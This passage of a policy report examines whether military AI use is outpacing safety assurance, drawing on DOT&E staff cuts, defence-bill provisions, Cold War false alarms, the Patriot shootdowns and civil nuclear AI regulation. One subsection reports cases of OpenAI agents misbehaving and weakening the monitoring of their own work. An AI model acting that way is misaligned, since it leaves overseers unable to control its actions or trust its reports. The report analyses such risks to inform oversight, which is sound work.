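None of these figures includes contractors, who may have been the larger loss. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Hegseth ended the office's contracts with 100 to 200 outside experts, many of them from nonprofit research centres. One of those centres also managed DoD's raw test data, and GAO found that staff lost access to it for about two months.

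GAO says several factors contributed to the shorter oversight list, so the staff cuts don't explain all of it. The list had grown from 237 programmes in 2021 to 266 in 2023 before it fell to 173. In their August letter, the lawmakers asked Hegseth how much of the reduction was due to the loss of staff and whether the services or defence companies had helped decide which programmes to remove.

The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes than before, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They thought this made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. This is testimony from people whose office had just lost most of its posts, and GAO doesn't report a case of a weapon reaching troops this way. But GAO itself concluded that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity for oversight.

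GAO also found that the office doesn't automatically oversee programmes on the "middle tier" path, which DoD uses for rapid prototyping and fielding. This gap could matter for fast-moving AI projects. As of February 2026, the office oversaw 15 of about 110 middle tier programmes, according to the lawmakers' letter. Staff worried that the services could use this path to avoid realistic tests.

The lawmakers write that all of the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July 2026. If DoD no longer publishes these reports routinely, outsiders can infer even less than before from the absence of a report on a particular system.

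### The case for a smaller test office

Hegseth's order called many of the office's functions redundant and not required by law, and estimated savings of about $300 million a year. DoD said it wanted to return the office to the role Congress had given it and to trust the services more. Frank Kendall, Air Force secretary under President Biden, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the office adds value but is burdensome, and that scaling it back might make sense because its scope had grown over the years.

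The strongest part of this argument is that the services have their own test organisations, so fewer overseers need not mean fewer tests. Its weak point is that these organisations are not independent of the services. William LaPlante, who ran DoD's weapons buying under Biden, doubted that the Air Force's test centre has the clout to get a problem fixed when the Air Force wants the weapon. DOT&E could take the same problem to Congress. The lawmakers' letter also refers to the services reducing their own testing capabilities, but gives no figures.

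Of the 15 posts that the office had regained by January 2026, six went to space and strategic warfare and four to cyber assessment, the areas closest to this subject. Land warfare, which had lost 15 posts, regained one. Congress may have helped cyber assessment recover, because the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 bars the department from eliminating certain cyber assessment teams without first making a formal certification to Congress.

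The older test system also had faults. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025) compared DoD's test policies with the practices of leading companies. Those companies involve testers from the start, test in short cycles, use detailed computer models of the product and regularly ask users for feedback. GAO found little of this in the policies for the two acquisition paths that account for most weapons spending. DoD's rules for buying software came closer to these practices.

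People who want faster deployment can fairly cite this report, because testing a finished product once, at the end, doesn't suit a model that changes every few months. But GAO recommends involving testers earlier and more often, which is hard with fewer testers. It also warned against blaming tests for delays, because they often only reveal that the original promises made for a programme were unrealistic. DoD fully accepted seven of the 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. The lawmakers wrote in August 2026 that DoD had not yet carried out any of them.

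A separate memorandum from November 2025 orders DoD to modernise its test facilities and reduce test oversight. The modernisation fits GAO's advice, but the reduced oversight fits it less well. GAO had finished its analysis by then and did not assess the memorandum.

### Why these figures don't measure nuclear certification

The military departments, not DOT&E, certify nuclear weapons and the software that controls them. The Air Force Safety Center certifies this software for the Air Force. DOT&E's reduction from 89 posts to 30 didn't cut the centre's staff or change the surety standards, so it doesn't show that nuclear certification has collapsed.

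The two systems overlap in some areas. DOT&E must report independently on tests of nuclear command and control systems, and its space and strategic warfare group is the one most likely to handle missile-warning satellites and new missiles. The group's three posts in June 2025 would have been very few for all of that work. GAO lists the group among the changes that followed Hegseth's order, so GAO's figure of 14 posts for May 2025 presumably counts the older posts that covered the same work.

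GAO found that the office had lost some of its secure workspace, which made it harder to oversee classified tests. It also suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require the office to cover classified programmes outside the major ones. Much of the nuclear enterprise is classified, so both problems could affect it more than they affect trucks or helicopters.

There is almost no public information about the capacity of the nuclear certification system. Public sources don't give the number of people who review nuclear software, how long a review takes or how many systems are waiting. The Air Force's promise not to slow programmes down could mean better methods or more pressure on reviewers, and Hays gave no backlog figure when he complained about satellite networks. Congress would learn far more about nuclear assurance from a classified count of reviewers and waiting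 times than from GAO's table.

The DOT&E figures also don't measure the testing of chatbots. The oversight list consists of weapon programmes, and GenAI.mil would be unusual on it. Comparing two million chatbot users with 45 test officials exaggerates the problem, because those officials would not have tested the chatbots anyway. The comparison is fairer for AI inside weapons and command systems. An order of March 2026 made Maven a formal acquisition programme, and it would be useful to know whether it is on DOT&E's list.

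Responsibility for evaluating commercial models is more scattered. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that DoD was not systematically collecting lessons from its AI purchases, including what testing terms to put in a contract. DoD agreed to fix this, but until it does, each office that buys a model may have to learn for itself which terms to ask for.

### What the law requires and what Congress may add

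Congress has pushed DoD to move faster and to test more, sometimes in the same act. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes provisions that are already law. Section 1533 requires DoD to set up a team to assess AI models and write a department-wide framework with performance standards and testing procedures. Other sections require isolated computing environments for experiments and a security policy that covers data poisoning and attempts to trick models into breaking their rules. Section 1521 also sets deadlines for officials who grant cloud software authority to operate.

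According to the lawmakers' letter, section 904 of the same act requires the Secretary to request enough money for the test office's director to carry out the office's legal duties. The lawmakers argue that DoD isn't meeting this requirement. GAO reported in June that the office was still analysing its workload, so there was no official figure yet for how many people it needs.

The assessment team could matter most for AI because its framework might give the services the common standard of evidence that Courtney found missing. To do that, the framework would need to set different requirements for different uses.

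Two sections of the House's defence bill for fiscal year 2027 go further. They are not law, because Congress had not finished the bill by early December. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes the House as friendlier to industry and the Senate as more rigid at times, so negotiators may well change both sections.

Section 1512 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, as a House subcommittee drafted it in May, would write the 30-day goal into law for DoD's shared AI platforms. It would require more safeguards than Hegseth's memorandum does, including adversarial security tests and a registry that tracks each model's versions and performance. DoD would also have to measure how long it takes to evaluate, authorise, deploy and update AI systems, and report to Congress each year on its progress towards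 the goal. This would give Congress a better basis for comparing fielding time with testing time.

The framework would have to comply with all applicable test requirements in "law, policy, and guidance". But DoD writes its own policy and guidance, and the board that Hegseth created can waive them. If DoD dropped a test requirement, a model could comply without the test. The section also leaves out software built for a single mission, which probably includes most tools made specifically for nuclear forces.

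Section 1513 would apply more directly to nuclear decisions. DoD Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before the services develop and field them. It doesn't cover a program that only advises a commander. The House provision would give DoD a year to revise the directive and write rules for AI that supports, recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions about the use of force, including planning and target development. On a plain reading, that covers a tool that helps draft nuclear strike options. Testing and training would have to match the risk of the mission, and officials would have to review approved systems periodically.

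The committee's summary of the bill promises "rapid revalidation", which means checking a system again quickly. The bill itself asks for procedures for "rapidly fielding capabilities following material changes to software, models, data, or operational context". DoD could satisfy that wording by retesting a changed system quickly or by quickly exempting it from retesting, and how much protection the bill gives after a model changes would depend on which it did.

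## What accidents and false alarms can and cannot show

The best public evidence on how often DoD's systems go wrong is the history of false alarms and mistaken shootdowns, since staff numbers and deployment dates indicate only how much checking DoD can do. The best-documented cases are decades old and none involved modern AI, but in each one, software reported that an attack was under way and people had only minutes to respond.

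### The simulated attack of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), the American and Canadian command responsible for missile warning, showed a mass Soviet attack. So did screens at the Pentagon's command centre and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. According to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a National Security Archive collection of declassified documents, ten fighters took off, and so did the President's flying command post, without the President on board.

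NORAD was using a simulated attack to test its new computers, and the simulation somehow crossed into the live warning display. Newspapers wrongly reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, wrote after four months of investigation that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

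The alarm came from testing. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) explains that NORAD had been testing software on the same computers it used to watch for real attacks. NORAD then got a separate test facility for $16 million. Of the old cases, this one most closely fits the claim that deployment outpaces assurance, because NORAD was using the new computers in 1979 but did not expect to finish testing them until November 1981.

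The public record is less clear about how the alarm ended. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was a minute away from calling President Carter when he learned that other warning systems showed no launches. The Archive's 2012 collection places this story in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates the call to June 1980.

### The faulty chip of June 1980

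At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) reconstructed the night for the Senate Armed Services Committee. Officers telephoned NORAD, which saw no missiles, but bomber crews started their engines anyway. The display cleared and then showed land-based missiles, and soon the Pentagon's screens showed an attack too. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat.

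NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that its communication lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A failing 46-cent chip randomly changed some zeros to 2s.

The chip was in the equipment that packaged results for transmission, not in the computer that analysed sensor data. NORAD did not check that outgoing messages matched what its computers had produced, and it had no display of what it was sending. Three days later, while NORAD was running the system in the same configuration to find the fault, the error came back and the bomber crews started their engines again.

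Officers recognised within minutes that the data was false. The sensors that fed directly into the command posts showed nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts received different numbers. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the human part of the system had worked. But they asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that began amid stray data, a question that concerns the "always" half of the always/never rule.

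The senators also criticised the rules for buying military computers as too slow and wanted to exempt missile warning from them. GAO found no link between those rules and the false alarms, and blamed faulty procedures and too few software checks. Faster purchasing would not have added a check on outgoing messages. Faster approval did help with testing, as officials approved the separate test facility in under two months instead of the usual 12 to 18.

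### The Soviet alarm of September 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, a computer processing data from the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites reported a missile launch from the United States, then several more a few minutes later. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025) writes that the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, and his crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction. But they could see the satellites' images, which did not confirm a launch, and Petrov reported the alarm as false.

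He also had doubts because an attack out of the blue seemed unlikely, a real one would involve more than a few missiles, and the Soviet military had accepted the system for service only nine months earlier. Investigators reportedly found that the software misread signals in difficult lighting, which earlier testing had evidently not covered well enough.

Arab News repeats the familiar claim that Petrov's decision prevented a nuclear strike, but Podvig thinks the danger is "somewhat exaggerated". False alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly, and there is no evidence that it was preparing to act on this one. At most, the leadership would have issued a preliminary command, which allowed a later launch order to go through, and then waited for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The case is good evidence that a sceptical officer with a second source can catch a software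 error, though it only weakly supports the claim that Petrov was the last safeguard.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot air defence system can fire automatically or leave the decision to its crew. On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both airmen. The software had wrongly classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and nobody caught the error in time.

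The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists the safeguards that failed:

- The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had a fault that its crew did not know about. A check before take-off had found nothing wrong.
- The Patriot battery could have tried a second identification code, but nobody had loaded it.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of other air traffic.
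- The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just Iraq's, and the descending Tornado met them.

The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The American investigation found that the crew had followed the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

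Commanders then kept launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before firing. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains how this safeguard failed on 2 April. Radar interference created a false missile track, and an officer ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only meant to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired, destroying a US Navy F/A-18 and killing the pilot.

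The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, wrote that the system for identifying friendly aircraft had already performed poorly in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, adds that there were reports of close calls in the 1991 Gulf War. The Army was so pleased with Patriot's performance in that war that it came to rely more on automatic mode, despite his warnings in 1992.

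The software was also a poor match for the war. *Machine Failing* (2024) blames this on a disconnect between Army users and the contractors who wrote the software. Patriot's automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but in 2003 its crews faced about 41,000 coalition flights and nine missiles that threatened defended areas. It did very well against the missiles, with at least eight successful interceptions. But with so many friendly aircraft flying, even a very rare error was likely to kill someone.

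### What carries over to AI

The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 started outside the programs that analysed sensor data. An AI model could likewise pass every test and still cause a false alarm if exercise data reached it or a faulty link corrupted its output. Testers therefore need to examine the whole path from sensor to screen, including the test equipment.

The cases also support giving officers data that does not pass through the AI. In 1980 officers could look at sensor feeds that bypassed the faulty chip, and in 1983 they could look at images that bypassed the faulty software. The crew that shot down the Tornado had little to go on besides Patriot's own classification.

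The officers' distrust of their equipment helped too. Podvig describes a malfunction in the mid-1970s that sent an alert order to about 30 Soviet missile command centres. Only one obeyed. The others recognised the order as a mistake. The US Army, by contrast, had trained Patriot crews to trust the software. A better warning system could produce fewer false alarms, but automation bias could make officers more likely to believe each one.

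Past errors may also have been easier to spot than AI errors will be. The random 2s of 1980 made no sense, whereas a language model can produce a false summary that is fluent and consistent, and every command post that received it would see the same account. The 1979 alarm is a closer comparison because its data was meant to look like a real attack. Fighters and the President's command post took off in response to that alarm but not to the 1980 alarms, although this may also be because NORAD had learned from the first one.

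### How little a clean record proves

No country has launched a nuclear weapon by accident or because of a false warning in about 80 years. Like a run of failure-free tests, this record only sets an upper limit on the risk, about 3.7% a year at 95% confidence, assuming the risk is constant and the years are independent. A 1% yearly risk would produce 80 years without such a launch 45% of the time, and a 0.1% risk would do so 92% of the time, so the record is only about twice as likely under a risk ten times lower. The record therefore cannot show whether Soviet designers achieved their goal of making an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

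The assumptions behind that limit are also doubtful, because the risk is higher in a crisis and depends on launch policy. Podvig thinks the most important Soviet safeguard was probably the decision not to rely on launching before enemy warheads exploded. A record built under that policy is weak evidence about the risk in a country that launches on warning. Russian doctrine has explicitly included that option since 2020.

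Most of the 80 years also passed before modern AI existed. If a country put an AI model into its missile-warning system tomorrow and nothing went wrong for five years, the same calculation would rule out only a yearly chance above 45%.

### What near misses add

Near misses are more common than disasters, so they provide more data. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences that American officers held between January 1979 and June 1980 to evaluate possible threats to North America. They also counted four "threat assessment conferences", the next level up, which included more senior officials. Nobody had ever convened the highest level, a "missile attack conference", which would include the President.

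Four in 147 is about 3%, a fair estimate of how often a possible threat led to the second step in that period. The estimate for the last step is much less precise. None of the four threat assessment conferences led to a missile attack conference, but that is compatible with a chance as high as 53% that any one of them would. Alarms that never reach the President also cannot show what a President would do, however many there are.

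Only two of the four threat assessment conferences resulted from computer problems. One of the others followed a Soviet training launch, and the other began when a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) recounts that Brzezinski's assistant, William Odom, told him this alarm had made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes". An AI tool that recognised falling debris might have made Odom's call to Brzezinski unnecessary.

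People can draw opposite conclusions from the same near miss. Hart and Goldwater insisted that the 1980 alarms had not brought the country close to nuclear war. In 1985, GAO told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both can be right, because bombers can take off too early without starting a war. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the same alarms could have turned out worse in a tense period or during Soviet missile tests. A near miss should therefore count as stronger evidence of danger if few safeguards were left, or if the ones that held might fail in a crisis.

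All this depends on records of near misses. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no records of false warnings from computer and communications faults, and its spokesmen could say only that they might happen two or three times a year. The public did not learn of another false alert, on 28 May 1980, until the Archive published the documents in 2012. False events were still occurring in 1985, according to GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*.

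Secrecy also keeps countries from learning from each other. In January 1978, a Soviet radar commander ran training data on a live computer to show a visiting official how the system worked. This accidentally sent the General Staff a false warning of a Chinese attack. NORAD had a very similar accident the next year.

### Minab and OpenAI's misbehaving agents

The United States has not disclosed whether it used AI in the 2026 strike on the school in Minab, according to Arab News. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, confirmed that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to process data and said humans always make the final decision to shoot. His statement makes AI involvement in the strike plausible but does not establish it.

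Even a confirmed AI error at Minab would not settle whether AI deployment in nuclear-adjacent systems is outpacing safety assurance. To judge whether AI made such mistakes more likely, investigators would need the error rates for all strikes involving AI and for comparable strikes without it. Nuclear warning systems also have different sensors, rules and crews from those involved in the strike. But a finding that analysts had accepted a wrong label without checking it would be a serious warning about the image analysis that feeds nuclear planning. For both Minab and the non-fatal incident behind New Lines' *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*, the first question is whether and how an AI system contributed.

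The cases OpenAI has published are better evidence of AI involvement. Fortune reported that by mid-October 2026 the company had disclosed 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. Later that month, according to ABC News, OpenAI described cases in which agents had weakened the monitoring of their own work. These cases show that current agents do not reliably stay within their instructions, but, like the war games, they don't provide a failure rate. Calculating one would also require knowing how many tasks the agents attempted and what share of their failures OpenAI noticed.

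They are also poor evidence about a classifier that can only label radar tracks, since it cannot change its own monitoring. They matter much more for a cyber-defence agent that can change settings on a command network. If the agent can alter its monitoring, its designers should not count that monitoring as an independent safeguard.

### What a military reporting system would need

Civil aviation has shown how to collect reports of near misses. American pilots and air traffic controllers can report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes their names and passes on the lessons. Promptly reporting an unintentional violation can also protect a pilot from a penalty. For serious events at American nuclear power plants, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also estimates how likely each event was to end in damage to the reactor core, given the safeguards that remained.

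A military system for reporting AI incidents would need similar protection for the people who use it. After the F/A-18 shootdown, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Officers who expect a reprimand have good reason not to report an error that hurt nobody.

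An investigation would also need good evidence. The British investigators had the Tornado's data recorder and wreckage, and they exchanged information with the US Army. For an AI tool, investigators would need a stored copy of the model and records of its instructions, the data it received, its output and what the officer saw. Without these, they could be unable to reproduce the failure, as NORAD was in 1980, especially if the supplier had since replaced the model.

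Someone must also have the authority to make the military services act on what they learn. The Army already knew about Patriot's identification problem from exercises, so another report would not have helped unless someone had been required to fix the problem.

The armed forces already investigate accidents, and the Air Force has a reporting category, "Dull Sword", for less serious safety problems with nuclear weapons. An intelligence analyst who catches a false sentence in an AI summary would probably not think to report it under that category. The Senate committee wants a central database, which suggests that DoD lacks an adequate one.

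Public databases are a poor substitute. The findings on the F/A-18 took more than 20 months to come out, according to a Washington Post article reproduced in the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI. The database's own summary of the case, *Incident 445*, wrongly assigns the Patriot to the Navy and describes an operator firing two missiles at the aircraft. It leaves out the order to bring the launchers to ready, the detail that designers of new systems most need to know.

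## AI in civil nuclear plants as a comparison

Civil nuclear power has the kind of incident reporting that the armed forces lack, and much of its use of AI is public. Plant owners announce their AI tools, and regulators publish their doubts about those tools. Outsiders can therefore check whether AI deployment is outpacing safety assurance in civil plants, where a mistake can also be catastrophic.

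### How regulators grade software

The more safety depends on a piece of software, the more proof regulators demand. An international standard, IEC 61226, sorts the functions of a plant's control equipment into three categories. Category A contains the functions that do most to prevent a serious accident. One is automatic shutdown, which the reactor protection system triggers when a measurement such as temperature passes a set limit. Category B functions support those in category A, and category C functions contribute to safety indirectly. Software in category A has to meet a stricter standard than software in B or C. A document-search program normally has no safety function, so it falls outside all three categories.

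Suppose a protection system may fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. By the 3/*n* rule, testers need 30,000 simulated demands without a failure to show that it meets this limit. An engineer using a search tool can check its answer against the document it cites, so one wrong answer in 100 may be tolerable, and 300 correct answers in a row would be enough to show that rate.

These standards predate modern AI. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) suggest considering autonomy as well as the consequences of failure. That gives four groups, for example:

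| | A person can check the output first | The AI acts with little or no checking |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure has little effect on safety** | Searching documents | Small adjustments that a separate safety system can override |
| **Failure could cause serious harm** | Helping to design or maintain safety systems | Controlling or protecting a reactor |

An AI application that looks harmless can still affect safety. The regulators give the example of AI that analyses maintenance data for a plant's turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine might then stop unexpectedly more often, and each stop can force the reactor to shut down. If emergency shutdowns rose from one a year to three, the yearly chance that the protection system fails when needed would roughly triple, even with no change to the system itself.

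The regulators wrote that, for the most serious uses, no method exists to quantify the probability that an AI component will fail. This is also a problem for the proposed ceiling on accidental launch, which depends on such probabilities. The regulators recommend using the simplest technology that will do the job and surrounding any AI with conventional equipment that limits what it can do.

### What plants use AI for

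Document search is by far the most common use of AI in civil nuclear plants. Nuclear News' *PG&E launches AI solution at Diablo Canyon* (2024) describes the first on-site generative AI at an American nuclear plant, Diablo Canyon in California. In August 2026 its supplier, Atomic Canyon (2026), announced that a similar tool, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), was available to the whole North American fleet. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes an IEEE Spectrum report that AI was offered for nearly all 94 American reactors in 2026 and accepted for most.

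NIVA answers questions in plain language and cites its sources. Plants tried it for six months before the launch. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reports that three industry bodies helped both to develop and to validate it, so the validation was not fully independent. The announcement gives no error rate. The missing error rate matters little while engineers read the documents NIVA cites. It will matter more for a troubleshooting feature that Atomic Canyon planned to pilot by the end of 2026, because an engineer who follows the tool's advice on a faulty pump relies on it much more than one who uses it to find the pump's manual.

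Most uses closer to safety are still proposals. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) found few operational uses of AI in nuclear installations worldwide, particularly in safety-related functions. In a sandbox, regulators and companies work out what evidence a new technology would need before anyone relies on it. ONR's latest sandbox ended in March 2026 and examined two kinds of use.

The first was weld inspection, proposed by Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building the Hinkley Point C power station. AI would examine X-ray images of welds first. A radiographer would then review every weld in which the AI found a serious defect, but only a sample of those it had cleared. The target is the current industry standard, a 90% chance of detecting a serious defect, shown with 95% confidence. Detecting 29 defects out of 29 would meet it (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.05), but an AI that passed could still miss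 almost one in ten. Real defects are rare, so developers may need synthetic images, much as developers of missile warning systems need simulated attacks. The test images all showed defects, so the tests could not measure how often the AI would reject a sound weld.

Sellafield and Nuclear Restoration Services proposed the other use, handling radioactive waste. In one version, AI picks out particular items from mixed waste, and a separate gamma detector checks those items. The detector would catch an item picked by mistake but, as described, not one the AI missed. The AI currently detects about 80% of the items, while the existing manual process puts none in the wrong category.

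AI has also controlled a small reactor. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes a July announcement about PUR-1, a low-power reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. A model trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns which actions earn a reward, helped smooth out small power changes by moving an auxiliary control rod. The reactor's own safety system could always overrule the model. This is weak evidence about AI control of a power station. When Purdue gave PUR-1 digital controls some years earlier, an NRC spokesman told Business Insider that the reactor had a "much simpler safety case to demonstrate". Public accounts describe no commercial power reactor under AI control.

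### AI on both sides of a licence application

AI also helps companies write the documents that regulators use to judge safety. Bill Gates, who founded the reactor company TerraPower, said in October 2026 that the company was using AI to check designs and prepare NRC paperwork for its plant in Kemmerer, Wyoming, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026). Jackson Harter of Idaho National Laboratory, who built reference models that the NRC uses to evaluate the Kemmerer reactor, told the newspaper that AI can get "between 70 and 90% of the way there" but that an expert must examine its output.

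Checking a licence application may soon take longer than writing it. FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* reports a test in which AI turned a safety analysis into a 208-page licence application in one day, instead of four to six weeks. An expert who spent ten minutes on each page would need about 35 hours to check it. Smith's *DOE Demonstrates AI Tool to Accelerate Nuclear Reactor Licensing* (2026) reports that the AI also identified missing information. This is useful, but neither account reports how many errors the draft contained.

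The NRC also plans to use AI. Its strategic plan of September 2025 lists reviews of licence renewals, power increases and advanced reactors among the possible uses. If an applicant and a reviewer used similar models, both could overlook the same mistake. FedScoop reports that an NRC official told a symposium in March 2026 that experts always validate the output. That protects the review only if the experts also read the application itself and not just an AI summary.

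### Guidance, but few rules specific to AI

The NRC reviewed its regulations and more than 500 guides and concluded in October 2024 that they were "generally sufficient" for AI, but it found some gaps. According to Nuclear Engineering International, guidance on safety-related software may need additions, and radiation safety guides are written on the assumption that certified professionals do work that companies might want to give to AI. Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) reported that the agency was considering more specific requirements. In November 2026, the NRC's website still described the existing rules as generally sufficient. The agency now calls AI "super intelligence" because of a presidential order, as its *Super Intelligence* (2026) explains.

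The Fierce Network opinion piece *Unregulated nuclear AI is here* criticises the NRC for calling its rules sufficient when it has none written for AI. "Unregulated" is an exaggeration, because the rules for safety software apply whatever technology it uses. But those rules suit software that doesn't change, and some AI systems keep learning while in use.

ONR sets goals and lets operators choose the technology, provided they show that they have reduced risks as far as is reasonably practicable. The sandbox found no fundamental conflict between this approach and the proposed uses, though ONR stressed that this was not a formal regulatory position. But research that ONR commissioned found no suitable way yet to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences. It suggested that many uses would still be possible if conventional equipment backed up the AI.

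Systems that keep learning in service are harder still to assure. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy report for ONR, explains that developers would have to show that every possible change in the system's behaviour was safe, which Adelard thinks is probably infeasible in most cases. ONR's sandbox considered only models that stop learning before they enter service. None of the three regulators appears to have issued a binding rule specifically for adaptive AI.

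Canada's main public statement is the 2024 joint paper, which is neither a requirement nor official guidance. The International Atomic Energy Agency has published an introduction to using AI in nuclear power. As of April 2026 it was preparing a document on safety and security, and ONR was chairing that work.

### Pressure on the regulators

Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, required the NRC to set deadlines of at most 18 months for decisions on new reactors and one year for decisions on keeping existing ones running. The order also led to a reorganisation of the NRC's technology office in June 2026, according to FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*. In July the agency proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*).

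The administration has also proposed cutting the NRC's 2027 budget by about 8% and eliminating nearly 200 posts, according to another opinion piece in Fierce Network, by Stephen Saunders. He argues that a weaker NRC will find it harder to refuse a licence, and notes that taxpayers would save little because licence fees already cover more than 80% of the budget. The administration calls the NRC "outdated and overly risk-averse" and says its caution holds back reactors the country needs. Industry leaders also want faster licensing. Maria Korsnick, head of the Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade group, said tools such as NIVA help companies license and run plants "safely and efficiently".

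Saunders is right that staff cuts could weaken reviews, although he doesn't say how many of the posts involve software or AI. The new fixed deadlines could add to the problem, especially for AI, because reviewers may need time to develop a test that does not yet exist. If the deadline comes before the test is ready, they must either refuse the application or accept weaker evidence.

Britain has a milder version of the same tension. One stated aim of ONR's sandbox was to "accelerate" the deployment of AI. ONR says a separate team will assess any real application to protect the regulator's independence.

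### Is deployment ahead of assurance?

AI deployment is probably growing faster than safety assurance at American nuclear plants. AI document tools spread from one plant to most of the fleet in under two years, while regulators published principles and studies but no AI-specific standard. However, this growth was mostly in uses that need little assurance.

AI does not seem to perform the functions that protect reactors yet, so there is no public evidence that safety assurance is falling behind there. It is less clear whether assurance is keeping up for AI-drafted safety documents, because companies and agencies have reported how much time the AI saves but not how many errors reviewers miss.

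The claim that deployment comes before assurance is mostly false where safety is at stake. The developers of the weld and waste tools must still produce evidence before anyone relies on those tools. The regulators admit that they lack methods for assuring high-consequence AI, and so far this has delayed deployment rather than led to deployment without proof. NIVA was introduced before any AI-specific standard existed, but it had been through a trial, and as a search tool it may not need such a standard.

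### What the armed forces could borrow

Graded requirements would be the easiest feature to transfer. Britain has started, with its Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator taking part in ONR's sandbox alongside Rolls-Royce Submarines. ONR also expects a new assessment whenever a company uses an AI tool for a different job, much like the firebreak that the Federation of American Scientists proposed for nuclear forces.

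The civil practice of giving a simple safety system authority over the AI is harder to copy. It works at PUR-1 because shutting down a reactor is normally safe, but a missile-warning system has no such safe state.

DoD could adopt the civil practice of publishing findings in part. ONR published the 80% detection rate for the waste tool, and DoD could publish similar figures for tools that inspect submarine welds or predict repairs. It could not safely publish how often a warning system misses a missile. It also could not match the civil industry's operating experience, because reactors run every day and their operators share fault records, while no country has experience detecting a large nuclear attack.

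Congress could in principle create an independent regulator by giving cleared experts outside the armed services the power to refuse certification. *Nuclear regulators spell out role in DOE, Pentagon reactor reviews* (Camacho, 2026) describes guidance that sets a small precedent by letting NRC staff observe, ask questions and comment during the Defense Department's safety reviews of reactors. But commenting is much weaker than a veto, and a President would probably insist on the power to overrule a veto in wartime. The NRC's recent experience also suggests that legal independence offers limited protection if the White House can set deadlines and seek staff cuts.

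Evidence is already moving in the other direction, from military to civil use. Patel (2026), in *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*, reports that since October commercial applicants have been able to support their applications with test data from the Energy and Defense departments. This could avoid repeating good tests, but weak military testing could then affect civil reactors too.

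## The argument for a growing gap, premise by premise

At civil nuclear plants, AI has spread fastest where mistakes do the least harm. People who see a more dangerous gap in the armed forces have to show that the same pattern doesn't hold there. Their argument has four premises:

1. Military adoption of AI is speeding up.
2. Assurance is not keeping pace.
3. The shortfall reaches systems that bear on nuclear decisions.
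4. It raises the risk of nuclear use or a nuclear accident.

The best evidence concerns the first two premises, which describe the armed forces as a whole. The conclusion covers a much smaller group of systems, so the argument depends heavily on the third premise.

### Speed and assurance across the armed forces

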